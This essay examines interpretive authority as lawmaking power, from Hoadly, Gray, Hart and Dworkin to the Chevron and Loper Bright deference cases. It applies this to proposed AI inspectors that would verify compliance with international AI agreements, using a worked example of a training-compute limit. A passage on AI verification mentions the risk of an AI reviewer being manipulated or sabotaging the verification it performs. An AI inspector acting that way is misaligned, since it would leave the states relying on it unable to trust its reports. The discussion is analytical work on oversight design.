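# Interpretive authority as lawmaking power: agencies, treaty bodies and AI inspectors

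## What it means to interpret a rule, and the example used here

Interpretive authority is the power to decide what a rule means in a way that others must follow, or in practice do follow. Judges have this power over statutes. Government agencies have some of it over the statutes they administer, though how much has long been disputed in American law. States share it over the treaties they make with each other. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every case, so whoever decides an unclear case also decides part of what the rule requires. People who had no say in that decision may then have to follow it.

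The same issue now arises with machines. Researchers who want governments to agree on limits to AI development have proposed that software, perhaps itself an AI system, should check whether each side complies. The agreement's terms must first be put into a form that the software can test against data, and whoever does this may settle points that the governments left open.

### Making, interpreting, applying and finding the facts

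Suppose a town council decides that drivers may park on the high street for at most two hours. A driver parks from 10:00 to 11:30, drives home to fetch something, and parks in the same bay from 11:45 to 1:15. A warden must then decide whether to write a ticket.

The council made the rule. The warden finds the facts: two stays of ninety minutes each, fifteen minutes apart. She interprets the rule when she decides whether "two hours" limits each stay or the total of a driver's stays. Then she applies it, which in this case takes only arithmetic. Each ninety-minute stay is under the limit, and the three-hour total is over it.

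The warden does her part in a single glance and might be surprised to hear that she had interpreted anything. The acts are still worth separating, because each goes wrong in its own way and has its own remedy. A driver who complains that the camera's clock ran fast is disputing a fact, and better evidence will settle it. If the warden has added up the time wrongly, she can add it up again. A driver who argues that separate stays should not be added together is disputing what the rule means, and no photograph will settle that. A driver who thinks two hours is too short has to take it up with the council.

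In arms control the same acts sit inside what specialists call verification. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, describes its purpose as letting the parties to an agreement determine whether the behaviour they observe is consistent with the restrictions they agreed. Observing behaviour is finding facts, and judging consistency is application. Interpretation hides in the word "restrictions", since the parties must already know what those restrictions are in the case before them. (Panda and McKeon do give definitions a heading of their own, as both annoying and critical.)

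War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* imagines an agreement between the United States and China on large AI training runs, and distinguishes two problems that monitors would face. One is detecting hidden clusters of chips. The other is accounting for and attributing a training run spread over several firms or countries. Both are mostly questions of fact, but the second also involves some interpretation, because even when everybody knows which firm did what, someone has to decide whether the pieces make up one run.

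### Why a clear rule can leave a case open

A rule is underdetermined when its text and the accepted methods of interpretation leave more than one defensible reading for some case. This can happen even without vague words such as "reasonable" or "near". On the parking sign, the meanings of "parking" and "two hours" are clear, but the sign doesn't give a unit of counting, and dictionary definitions don't supply one.

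The usual next step is to ask what the rule is for. If the council wanted to keep spaces turning over, a driver who leaves and comes back has complied, since someone else could have taken the bay. If the council wanted to stop shop workers from parking on the street all day, the returning driver is doing what the rule was meant to prevent. The minutes of the council meeting might show which purpose the councillors had in mind, or that they had different purposes, or that nobody raised the point. Many British parking signs also forbid return within a stated period, and a council that adds this line settles the question by making a rule.

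A warden who takes "two hours" to mean ninety minutes has made a mistake, because no accepted method of interpretation supports that reading. But if one warden adds the two stays together and her colleague counts them separately, each has made a choice. As a rough test, a case calls for a choice if a competent reader who knew all the facts and the whole drafting history could hold either view without making a mistake.

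The line between the two is open to argument. Some lawyers believe that careful enough reasoning always yields one best answer, which would mean that any apparent choice between answers rests on a mistake nobody has found yet. Even if they are right, wardens and drivers will often disagree about which answer is best, and someone's answer has to stand in the meantime. Some legal theorists treat whoever has the final say as the real lawmaker.

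The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Testing can catch errors when there is a correct answer to test against. When several readings are defensible, there is no correct answer until someone with authority chooses one, so the question is who should have that authority.

### AI inspectors and encodings

An AI inspector here means an AI system that examines a party's activities and reports to the other parties only what it classes as violations of agreed rules. This restriction makes the idea attractive, because a state that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors may reveal commercial and military secrets while proving that it is complying. The War on the Rocks article calls for monitoring with "filterability", meaning that the compliance claim can be separated, technically and institutionally, from everything else the monitor might learn. It adds that whether such filtering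 would hold against a determined state remains conjecture.

Several proposals come close to such an inspector. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. One is to have an AI screen all the code at high-risk organisations and give human inspectors only the findings relevant to compliance, without proprietary details. The paper's sample finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". The finding combines a fact about what the code does with a conclusion that it is restricted. The conclusion depends on a judgement about how different an algorithm must be to count as novel, and a reader of the finding would not see how the system made that judgement.

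The law-and-security publication Lawfare describes a cryptographic way to get a similar result. One state runs agreed code on its own private data, and the other sees only the output, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. This proof is a strong guarantee for fact-finding and application, but it doesn't show that the code is a sound reading of the treaty.

The encoding is whatever turns a rule's words into the inspector's verdicts. It may be program code, a numerical threshold, written instructions, worked examples or a trained model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of tester. Hard-coded tests are programs with every step specified in advance, which takes a lot of foresight. Human auditors and AI auditors both devise new tests as they go, and operators can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards. All three need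 an encoding in this broad sense, even if the human auditor's is only a manual and a habit of mind. The information a test releases can range from a single yes or no on compliance to unlimited intermediate results. An AI inspector as defined here is near the yes-or-no end of this range.

Scher leaves open where the boundary of restricted research lies, and Baker and colleagues treat writing effective technical rules as a separate, unfinished task. Research on verification can reasonably set these questions aside, but someone must later decide what the rules mean, possibly the engineer who builds the test.

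*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a related kind of system, the *treaty-following* agent, which carries out a state's instructions but refuses any that would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent interprets the treaty to govern its own conduct, whereas an AI inspector interprets it to judge someone else's.

As of autumn 2026, no AI inspector is publicly known to have served an international agreement, though an unannounced trial is possible. The nearest thing to a government commitment is a statement President Trump made to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. According to the newsletter essay *The Invisible Inspectors*, he said his administration would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the global ban on such weapons. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, still describes the ban as lacking any independent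 inspection body. Outside treaties, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) offers only a blueprint for an algorithmic "Inspector" that would assess AI systems against laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

There are technical reasons for the absence. Baker and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for auditing. Scher wrote a year later that any AI reviewer would have to resist manipulation by those it inspects, refrain from sabotaging the verification itself, and be good at the work. Outsiders would also need some way to confirm that the right review took place every time.

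An AI inspector would also break with custom. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 99 verification mechanisms across 31 arms control agreements. The parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, and under 53 percent of those in agreements among more parties, where a body set up by the treaty or an existing outside body handles the rest. So in two-party agreements, a state worried about cheating has nearly always examined the evidence itself and been free to form its own view of what the rule means. It would lose both access to the evidence and that freedom if a machine did the inspecting and reported only violations.

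### Two training jobs and one limit

In the invented example used here, two states agree that neither will conduct "a training run" above 10^26 operations. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and developers use the total count as a rough measure of how much computing went into a model.

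One of the states uses 7×10^25 operations to train a model initially. After a gap, it uses another 5×10^25 to train the same model further. An AI inspector has complete and accurate logs of both jobs. The state has no hidden cluster, and nobody disputes the figures.

Encoding A counts each job separately. The jobs come to 70 and 50 percent of the limit, so the inspector finds no violation and sends no report. Encoding B adds up all the work on one model:

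7×10^25 + 5×10^25 = 1.2×10^26

That is 20 percent over the limit, and the inspector reports a violation.

The agreed text doesn't settle whether A or B is correct, and there are respectable arguments for both. In favour of A, the parties wrote "a training run" and could have written "a model" if they had meant that. Under A, a state can also tell before starting a run whether it is lawful, regardless of any earlier training. In favour of B, the parties presumably cared about how powerful a model becomes, which depends on all the training it receives. Under A, a developer could stop just short of the limit, resume training the same model the next day, and never breach the agreement.

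Each encoding also requires further choices. Developers routinely resume a job from a saved copy after a hardware failure and regard the whole as one run, so under A the programmer must decide how long a pause, or how large a change of data or method, makes a new run. Under B she must decide when a model stops being the same model, for instance if a developer copies it and trains the copy. She can't leave these questions open, as a diplomat can, because the program has to return some result when the case comes up.

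Careful drafting helps up to a point. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". It treats post-training (training after a model's initial training) as a separate run with a limit of 10^23 operations, compared with 10^24 for training runs generally. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the same two limits.

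If the two states in the example had copied that ratio and capped post-training at 10^25, the second job, at 5×10^25, would be a violation under either encoding. A less obvious case would still be open. Suppose the same state followed its initial 7×10^25 with four smaller jobs of 9×10^24 each. Every job would be within its ceiling, but the total for the model would be 1.06×10^26. Neither the definition nor the article on training limits in the *Tentative Draft* has a rule for adding successive runs together. One could argue that the series is a single "computational process", particularly as the definition expressly covers curriculum training, which proceeds in stages. One could equally argue that the jobs count separately, because the draft calls post-training "a training run" in its own right.

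The two encodings also give the other state different information. Under B it receives a report, the accused state protests that the jobs were separate, and the disagreement over meaning comes into the open. Under A it receives nothing, so it cannot tell whether there was no second job or there was one that the encoding classed as permitted. The *Tentative Draft* has a similar asymmetry, even though people would run its agency. The agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. If it finds one, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The parties can therefore check a reading only when it is strict enough to produce an accusation.

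Suppose the inspector runs on encoding A for five years and nobody complains. The agreement's text is the same and nobody has followed a procedure for amending it, so whether the agreement has changed in law depends on how treaty law treats the parties' conduct, including their silence. Whether it has changed in practice is a separate question. If both governments understood the limit at signing as a cap on each model, they now live under a looser rule than the one they accepted, however a court would read the text. If they had never thought about it, the encoding has given them a rule where they had none, and "change" is less obviously the right word. The agreement could also change in law but not in practice, if the parties formally adopted B's way of counting while the inspector kept running A because nobody had updated it.

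## When a final interpreter becomes a lawmaker

Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, argued in a sermon before King George I on 31 March 1717 that no church can bind Christians to its own reading of Christ's laws. Whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret any written, or spoken laws", he said, is "truly the lawgiver, to all intents and purposes", rather than the person who first wrote or spoke them. Lawyers still quote this sentence from the sermon, *The nature of the kingdom, or church, of Christ*, which a Boston collection reprinted in 1823 as *Kingdom of Christ*.

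Hoadly limits the claim in his next paragraph, which lawyers quote less often. Human societies sometimes have to leave interpretation to people who did not make the laws. He thought this did no harm, because the legislators can see what is happening and take interpretation back, so they remain the legislators. Christ, Hoadly argues, has never stepped in since he first gave his law. A church with absolute authority to interpret that law would therefore rule a kingdom of its own.

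Hoadly also complained that words such as "religion", "worship" and "prayer" had kept their sound while people loaded them with new meanings. Prayer had begun as a calm address to a father and had come to mean a kind of heat, so that honest people worried they were incapable of it. This is close to silent amendment, in which the rule people live under changes while its text stays the same and its makers don't notice. (In Hoadly's case the lawgiver presumably does notice, and the trouble is only that he does not intervene.)

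In *Defence of Church Principles*, his letters to Hoadly of 1717 to 1719, the clergyman William Law answered a related argument by saying that it would equally undermine the authority of parents, masters and princes, none of whom has absolute authority. The same could be said of interpreters, since many have some authority but very few have absolute authority.

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, took Hoadly's sentence further in *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909). In a part later reprinted as *A Realist Conception of Law*, he defines the law of a state as the rules its courts lay down for deciding rights and duties. He says that if half a dozen old gentlemen make up a country's highest court, no rule they refuse to follow is law there. Gray argues that if absolute authority to interpret the law makes someone the lawgiver, absolute authority to say what the law is must do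 so all the more. He did not think judges decide on a whim, since the state directs them to sources such as statutes. But he considered a statute only a source of law, and the law itself to be what the courts make of it.

Gray's main example is a reservoir that bursts through no fault of its owner and floods a neighbour's land. English courts let the neighbour recover his losses, and Massachusetts followed them, but Gray believed New Jersey did not. He then supposes that the accident happens in Nevada, and that the state has no statute, precedent or custom on the point. The court must still decide, and if it denies the neighbour compensation, that is the law of Nevada, even if a perfectly wise observer would think the ruling wrong. Gray holds that a week earlier there was no law on the point. He adds that a mistake by Isaac Newton about the earth's orbit would not have changed the orbit,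 whereas people have to obey a court's mistaken ruling because the sheriff will enforce it.

### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the reasoning behind Hoadly's sentence runs like this:

1. Some rules are underdetermined for some cases.
2. Somebody's reading settles those cases.
3. Nobody reviews that reading.
4. Later cases follow it.
5. So whoever gave the reading has fixed part of what the rule requires.

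The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen gave the best-known account of how a rule can leave a case open. In an essay first published in 1934, Kelsen (1990) says that officials interpret a general rule whenever they use it to decide a particular case. *Validity and Correctness in Kelsen's Theory of Legal Interpretation* quotes his description of the rule as "simply a frame", within which several applications are possible, all conforming to the rule. Sometimes the lawmaker leaves this room on purpose. A health law may order residents to take "certain precautions" in an epidemic and let the authorities choose them according to the disease. At other times the room is unintended, for example because a word is ambiguous or two provisions of the same statute contradict each other.

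As Stanley Paulson explains Kelsen's view, a scholar can list the readings that a law allows, but an official has to pick one. Kelsen thought the law provides no method for ranking these readings, so the official makes law by choosing. Kelsen called the official's choice "authentic interpretation", a term that international lawyers reserve for an interpretation by all the parties to a treaty.

Kelsen often wrote as if every rule were open in every case. The legal philosopher Ruiz Manero objected that Kelsen's list of causes shows only that some rules are open in some cases. Eugenio Bulygin, another legal philosopher, agreed with Kelsen but for a reason Kelsen had not given. He thought some vagueness always remains because rules use general words and judges face particular facts. Hoadly's argument does not need every rule to be open in every case, since a few open cases give an interpreter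 something to decide.

Gray expected somebody's reading to settle an open case because courts exist to keep the peace by deciding disputes, and a judge can't refuse to decide one just because the law gives no answer. Still, a court can decide a case without settling what any rule means. Gray imagines an American state where a statute punishes anyone who sells wine, and where juries hate the statute so much that they won't convict. Each acquittal ends the case for that defendant, but no jury has interpreted "wine" or "sell", and the next one is free to convict.

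The text usually cited on finality is Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953). According to the Federal Judicial Center's page on the case, the question was how federal courts should judge the fairness of state trials when a prisoner asks for habeas corpus, an order that makes the jailer justify the detention. Jackson disliked giving convicts what amounted to a second trial. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some of the decisions because judges see things differently, and that a reversal doesn't prove justice has been better done. He said of himself and his colleagues that "we are infallible only because we are final", and that a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

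Jackson was using "infallible" in an odd sense. A final court may still be wrong, but nobody has the power to overrule it. In one of the cases decided with *Brown*, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, a state court had refused to hear an appeal from prisoners sentenced to death because they completed it one day after the sixty-day limit. If a court with no one above it had ruled that sixty-one days fall within a sixty-day limit, the prisoners would have had their appeal, but the court would still have misread the rule.

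Kelsen accepted that an official's decision can fall completely outside the frame and still be valid until a competent body annuls it. To explain this, he supposed that the higher rule contains a tacit alternative, under which officials should stay within the frame but whatever they decide counts until it is annulled. Bulygin objected that such a rule no longer forbids anything, because every possible decision conforms to it. *Validity and Correctness* suggests a better solution, which is to separate a decision's validity (whether it binds people) from its correctness (whether it fits the rule). A final court decides what binds people, but adopting a bad reading doesn't make that reading correct.

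A reading that binds only the two people in court does little beyond settling their dispute. It starts to work as a rule when other courts and officials follow it, and legal systems differ in how far they do. Gray observed that past judges had built most of the common law, while French courts might care little for what earlier French judges had said. Courts can also reverse their own precedents. In 1849 the highest court of Massachusetts held that if a man hired a horse on a Sunday to drive to one place and drove it to another, the stable-keeper could not sue him for misusing it. In 1871 it held that he could. Gray used the change to mock the idea that judges discover law, because at most one of the two decisions can have discovered it.

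If every step holds, the interpreter has settled the part of the rule that was open. Hoadly and Gray make the much stronger claim that the interpreter is the author of the clear parts too.

### Hart's scorer

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered this larger claim in chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He begins with a game that has no official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree because it is usually obvious whether somebody has scored.

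Now the players appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. The scoring rule stays the same, but they have added a second rule about whose application of it counts. A player who calls out the score is still applying the scoring rule, and she may be right when the scorer is wrong, though her call no longer affects the result.

Hart compares this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. A player's remark about the score can only be a guess at what the scorer will say. The scorer cannot make a mistake, because he has no other rule to misapply. He might happen to award points in some regular way, and people might enjoy playing, but they would not be playing cricket or baseball.

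Hart compares a court to the scorer in an ordinary game, whose rulings are final but who is still supposed to apply the scoring rule. In his view, people who say that the law is whatever the courts say it is confuse this with a game of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Their slogan is also useless to the scorer, because knowing that his answer will stand doesn't help him decide whether the ball crossed the line.

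Hart accepted that courts make law at the edge of a rule, where it is doubtful whether its general words apply. He objected to extending that claim to the core of clear cases.

No further rule can guarantee that a final scorer will follow the scoring rule. The players could appoint a second scorer to check the first, but someone fallible must still have the final say, and no set of rules can provide a remedy for every breach. The game continues because the scorer generally treats the scoring rule as the standard for his rulings, and the players expect him to. He may make an honest mistake or be drunk, and his bad rulings will still count towards the result. The game can survive some bad rulings, but if they become common, or if the scorer openly abandons the rule, the players may stop accepting his rulings. If they continue to accept them, they are now playing scorer's discretion, whatever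 they call it. Hart doesn't say how many bad rulings it takes to change the game, and it is hard to see how anyone could set a number.

This assumes that the players can watch the ball and know roughly what the score should be, so they can tell when the scorer departs from the rule. Players who saw only the final score could not tell whether the scorer was following the rule. States that relied on an AI inspector that reported only violations would be in much the same position.

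Rulings can also drift in a way that Hart's players might miss even with a clear view of the field. Suppose the parking warden from the earlier example accepts that a driver who leaves for an hour and comes back has begun a new stay. The next warden, following her, accepts half an hour, and a later one five minutes. Each ruling is a defensible step from the last, and nobody has rejected the two-hour limit, but drivers can now park all day if they leave for five minutes every two hours. Precedent makes this drift easier because each doubtful case, once decided, becomes a clear one for whoever decides next.

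### Whether hard cases have right answers

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, rejected the argument's first step, that judges run out of law in hard cases. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that this principle was already part of the law when the judges relied on it.

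Ronald Dworkin's *Hard Cases* (1975) imagines a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability. Hercules works out the theory that best fits and justifies the existing law as a whole, and decides each case by it. Ordinary judges attempt the same thing and do it less well. On this view, a hard case normally has a right answer even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction.

Dworkin had also pointed out, in *The Model of Rules* (1967), that people use "discretion" in different senses. A baseball umpire at second base has discretion in the sense that no other umpire can overrule him on whether the runner beat the ball. A sergeant ordered to take any five men he likes has discretion in a stronger sense, since no standard governs his choice. The umpire must still apply a standard, even though his call is final. Hart could have agreed with that, though he thought judges do have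 something like the sergeant's freedom in cases that a rule does not clearly settle.

Gray's Nevada example works whether or not hard cases have right answers. He grants, for the sake of argument, that one of the two rules about reservoirs is right, but notes that people in a state whose court chose the other rule must still follow it. Dworkin could accept this, because his theory lets a mistaken precedent keep its direct force without influencing other cases. He would insist only that the Nevada court got the law wrong, whereas Gray says it made the law.

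Dworkin's objection therefore matters a great deal to the legal question of what the rule required before the court decided, but it has hardly any bearing on which rule people now live under. If Dworkin is right, the losing side can also argue that the court took away a right they already had, and can keep arguing this until a later court agrees.

The French legal theorist Michel Troper's realist theory of interpretation rejects Kelsen's view that a rule's words set a frame for interpreting it, even if a final court could get away with leaving that frame. Troper argues that a legislature enacts only a text. The rule is what the text means, and the only meaning with legal effect is the one chosen by a body whose reading nobody can challenge. On this view, a final court cannot misread a statute, because there is no rule to misread until the court has interpreted the text.

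A French case from 1950, *Dame Lamotte*, makes the theory look more plausible. A statute excluded every administrative or judicial appeal against certain grants of farmland. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that the statute did not exclude its own power to review the grants for illegality. That reading stood despite the statute's very plain wording.

In Troper's theory, courts are still constrained, but by their position among other institutions rather than by the words of the statute. A court that wants lower courts to follow it has to be consistent enough for them to know what to follow, and a parliament that dislikes a ruling can pass a new statute.

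This last claim is hard to sustain, because a judgment is also a text. If texts have no meaning until somebody with final authority reads them, the supreme court's judgment has none until lower courts, the police and the prison service have read it, and the power to make law passes to whoever acts last. If those people can follow a clear judgment without inventing its meaning, a court should be able to follow a clear statute. Hart's account can accommodate *Dame Lamotte*, because a legal system can survive an occasional ruling of that kind, much as a cricket match can survive a bad call. Troper's account has more difficulty with the ordinary cases in which judges simply apply plain words.

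### What makes the power larger or smaller

If Hart is right, final interpreters make law when they decide cases that a rule doesn't clearly settle. How much law they make depends partly on how many such cases there are. A ban on careless driving leaves far more cases open than a speed limit does. Review by someone else reduces the interpreter's power if people ask for it, so a right of appeal changes very little when appealing costs more than the sum in dispute. Precedent increases the power, because one decision then governs cases that the interpreter never sees.

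Hoadly thought that legislators stay in charge because they watch what happens and can step in. Their control therefore depends on whether they can see how an interpreter reads the law and how hard it is to override that reading. They cannot correct a reading they have never heard of. If a correction needs everyone's consent, any member who gains from the reading can block it, so a reading that most members dislike may last indefinitely. But an interpreter who expects the lawmakers to step in may hold back, so the possibility of an override can limit the interpreter's power even if it is never used.

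A football referee has great power over the result of a match but almost none over the rules of football. He decides on the spot whether a tackle was careless, which leaves him a lot of room for judgment. In the top competitions a video assistant may advise him to look again, but the final decision is his. However, thousands of people watch him make that decision, and next week's referee doesn't have to follow it. The body that writes the laws of the game also meets every year and can reword them, as it has done more than once with handball.

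The U.S. Supreme Court has no court above it, and lower courts must follow its interpretations. It publishes its reasons, so its interpretations are easy to see. How hard it is to override the Court depends on which text it has interpreted. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Court held that the time limit for complaining about unequal pay begins with the original pay decision, so a woman who learned of the inequality years later was too late. Congress changed the statute in 2009 so that each unequal pay cheque restarts the time limit. If the Court had been interpreting the Constitution, overriding it would usually have required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The Court therefore has much more lawmaking power when it interprets the Constitution than when it interprets an ordinary statute.

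A tax office is the first to interpret the tax code, and for most people its interpretation is also final. Taxpayers can appeal against its decisions, but few will go to court over a small sum. The office's staff apply the same manual to millions of returns, so the manual works much like precedent even if it has no legal force.

As with an AI inspector, people protest when an agency reads the tax code harshly but usually don't notice when it reads the code generously. Other taxpayers who do find out may have no remedy. In 1981 the House of Lords held that a British federation of small businesses did not have a sufficient interest to challenge the Inland Revenue's promise not to pursue old taxes from casual print workers in Fleet Street. That dispute was about enforcement, but a lenient reading of the tax code would be about as hard for outsiders to bring to court. When an agency's reading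 does reach court, the judges must decide how much weight to give it. In the United States, *Loper Bright* replaced the rule that judges had followed under *Chevron*.

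## Deference to agencies: from Chevron to Loper Bright

In 1977 the United States Congress amended the Clean Air Act to deal with places that had missed the national air-quality standards. States with such places had to require a permit to build or modify a "major stationary source" of pollution, with stringent conditions such as making new equipment meet the lowest emission rate achievable for its type. A major source could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year, but Congress did not specify whether the source was a whole factory or a single piece of equipment inside it. An older definition in the Act covered "any building, structure, facility, or installation", which could mean either.

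Suppose a steelworks in one of these places installs a furnace that emits 100 tons of a pollutant a year and cuts another furnace's emissions by the same amount. In August 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Act, adopted a rule that counted both the whole plant and each component as sources. A significant increase at either level required a permit, even if cuts elsewhere in the plant cancelled it out, so the steelworks would have needed a permit for its new furnace.

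Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and his administration began reviewing regulatory burdens. That October, although Congress had not changed the statute, the EPA let states treat everything on the site as one source, as if it were all under a single bubble. In a state that adopted this definition, the steelworks' emissions changed by 100 − 100 = 0 tons, so it needed no permit.

Like the two-hour parking sign, the word "source" did not specify what counted as one unit. The EPA had already gone back and forth on this during the 1970s. The federal appeals court in Washington had its own rule, which required the bubble in programmes to keep clean air clean and forbade it in programmes to improve dirty air. When environmental groups challenged the 1981 regulation, that court struck it down.

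### Chevron's two steps

In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and upheld the EPA's bubble policy. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for all six justices who took part, set out two questions for courts reviewing an agency's reading of a statute it administers.

1. Has Congress directly addressed the precise point? The court uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to find out. If the answer is clear, the court enforces it, whatever the agency thinks.
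2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, is the agency's reading a permissible one? If it is, the court must accept it, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

Chevron's second step is deference in the full sense. In Kelsen's terms, the court checks where the limits of the frame lie, and the agency chooses an interpretation within them.

Stevens found that Congress had wanted both economic growth and cleaner air but had not decided whether to allow the bubble. He reasoned that balancing the two was a policy choice better left to an agency than to judges, who are not experts and do not answer to voters. The EPA was still owed deference after changing its mind, he added, because an agency ought to keep reconsidering whether its policy is wise. The owner of the steelworks therefore faced a different rule in 1981 from the one a year earlier, even though Congress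 had not amended the Clean Air Act in between and both of the EPA's readings might have been lawful.

The justices later narrowed the doctrine. From 2001 they generally reserved it for interpretations an agency had reached through formal procedures, such as publishing a draft regulation and inviting comments. They also refused to apply it to questions of great economic and political significance.

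### Agencies that overrode courts and read their own rules

*Chevron* left open what should happen when a court had interpreted an ambiguous statute before the agency did. The Supreme Court answered that question in *Brand X* (2005), a dispute about cable internet. In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had decided that internet access over cable was not a "telecommunications service", a label that would have brought heavier regulation. A federal appeals court in California rejected the FCC's reading because the court had earlier read the statute the other way, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared with Competing ISPs* (2005) recounts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas.

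Under *Brand X*, a court's earlier reading bound the agency only if the court had found the statute unambiguous. If the judges had merely picked the better of two possible readings, the agency could later adopt the other, and the courts would have to accept it. Gray's claim that the law is whatever the courts lay down does not fit this arrangement well, because an agency could replace an appeals court's interpretation of an ambiguous statute with its own.

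The Supreme Court has also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulations. This doctrine is named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997) but goes back to 1945.

The legal scholar John Manning had set out the main objection in 1996. When Congress writes a vague statute, it gives power to whoever interprets the statute, so it has some reason to be precise. An agency that writes a vague regulation and then interprets it keeps that power. It can wait for a case to arise and then announce what the regulation means, without the public consultation it would have needed to write that meaning into the regulation. The people it regulates may learn what the regulation requires only after they have broken it.

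In *Kisor v. Wilkie*, the Supreme Court (2019) declined to abandon *Auer* but narrowed it. The legal journalist Amy Howe reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs accepted that a veteran, James Kisor, had post-traumatic stress disorder, but refused him benefits going back to 1983, and that an appeals court deferred to the department's reading of its own regulation. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a judge must first work through the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose, and may defer only if it is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Kisor Means for the Future of Auer Deference* divides the last step of the test into three further conditions: the reading must be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgement.

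Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, answered Manning's objection by saying there was "no real evidence" that agencies write vague rules on purpose, Courthouse News Service reported. That is a fair point, but such evidence would be hard to find, because an agency that left a rule vague deliberately would be unlikely to say so, and most vague rules have an innocent explanation. Agencies also have a reason to write clearly, since people can't easily comply with a rule they don't understand.

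An older and weaker principle comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which workers at a meat-packing plant claimed overtime for nights spent on call in case of fire. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency's view deserves weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, and that it may have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". A judge applying *Skidmore* considers the agency's view but never has to accept a reading she thinks is wrong, so this is not deference as defined here.

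### The herring boats

The case that ended *Chevron* was about who pays for observers on fishing boats. A federal statute lets fisheries regulators require boats to carry observers, who collect data for managing fish stocks. Congress named three groups of boats that must pay for their observers, and for two of them it capped the fees at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It said nothing about boats that fish for Atlantic herring. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a rule under which herring boats might have to hire observers themselves. The agency estimated that this could cost up to $710 a day and reduce an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

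Both sides had reasonable arguments. One appeals judge thought that because Congress had specified who pays for observers in three situations, it had withheld the power to make businesses pay in all others. A different appeals court reasoned that regulated businesses normally pay for their own compliance, and pointed out that the statute penalizes failure to pay for observers. Two appeals courts upheld the rule, relying partly on *Chevron*.

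In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron* and sent the cases back to the lower courts. The Court had agreed to consider only whether to keep *Chevron*, so it did not decide who should pay for the observers.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Under section 706, a reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law" and interpret statutory provisions. Roberts reasoned that Congress had told courts to be deferential about an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but gave no such instruction for questions of law. Congress had also put constitutional and statutory interpretation in the same phrase, and nobody thinks courts should defer to agencies about the Constitution. He added that judges in the 1940s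 already regarded the meaning of statutes as a matter for courts, so Congress would have said so if it had wanted to change that.

*Chevron*'s defenders answered that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it implicitly asks the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Roberts called this a fiction because many ambiguities are accidental. When a court finds one in a case that doesn't involve an agency, it works out the best reading and doesn't assume that Congress delegated the question to anybody. He thought courts should do the same when an agency is involved, and wrote of a reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

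Judges can consider an agency's expertise without being bound by its conclusion. Roberts kept *Skidmore* for this purpose, and thought an agency's view especially useful if it dates from the time of the statute and has stayed the same since.

*Loper Bright* also left agencies considerable discretion. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice. Congress may do so expressly, as when it exempted some domestic workers from minimum-wage law and let the Secretary of Labor define the terms of the exemption. It may also tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In such cases the court sets the outer limits of the agency's authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. This review can closely resemble *Chevron*'s second step, but the court must first find an actual delegation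 and can't infer one from ambiguity alone.

Decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* also survive, including *Chevron*'s own ruling on the bubble. A court's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule such a decision. Roberts did not say what happens if an agency now wants to depart from a reading that a court upheld. *Chevron* held that the EPA may treat a whole plant as one "stationary source", but did not decide whether that is the best reading of the term. If the EPA went back to counting furnaces one by one, a court might have to decide that question for the first time.

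### Kagan's dissent

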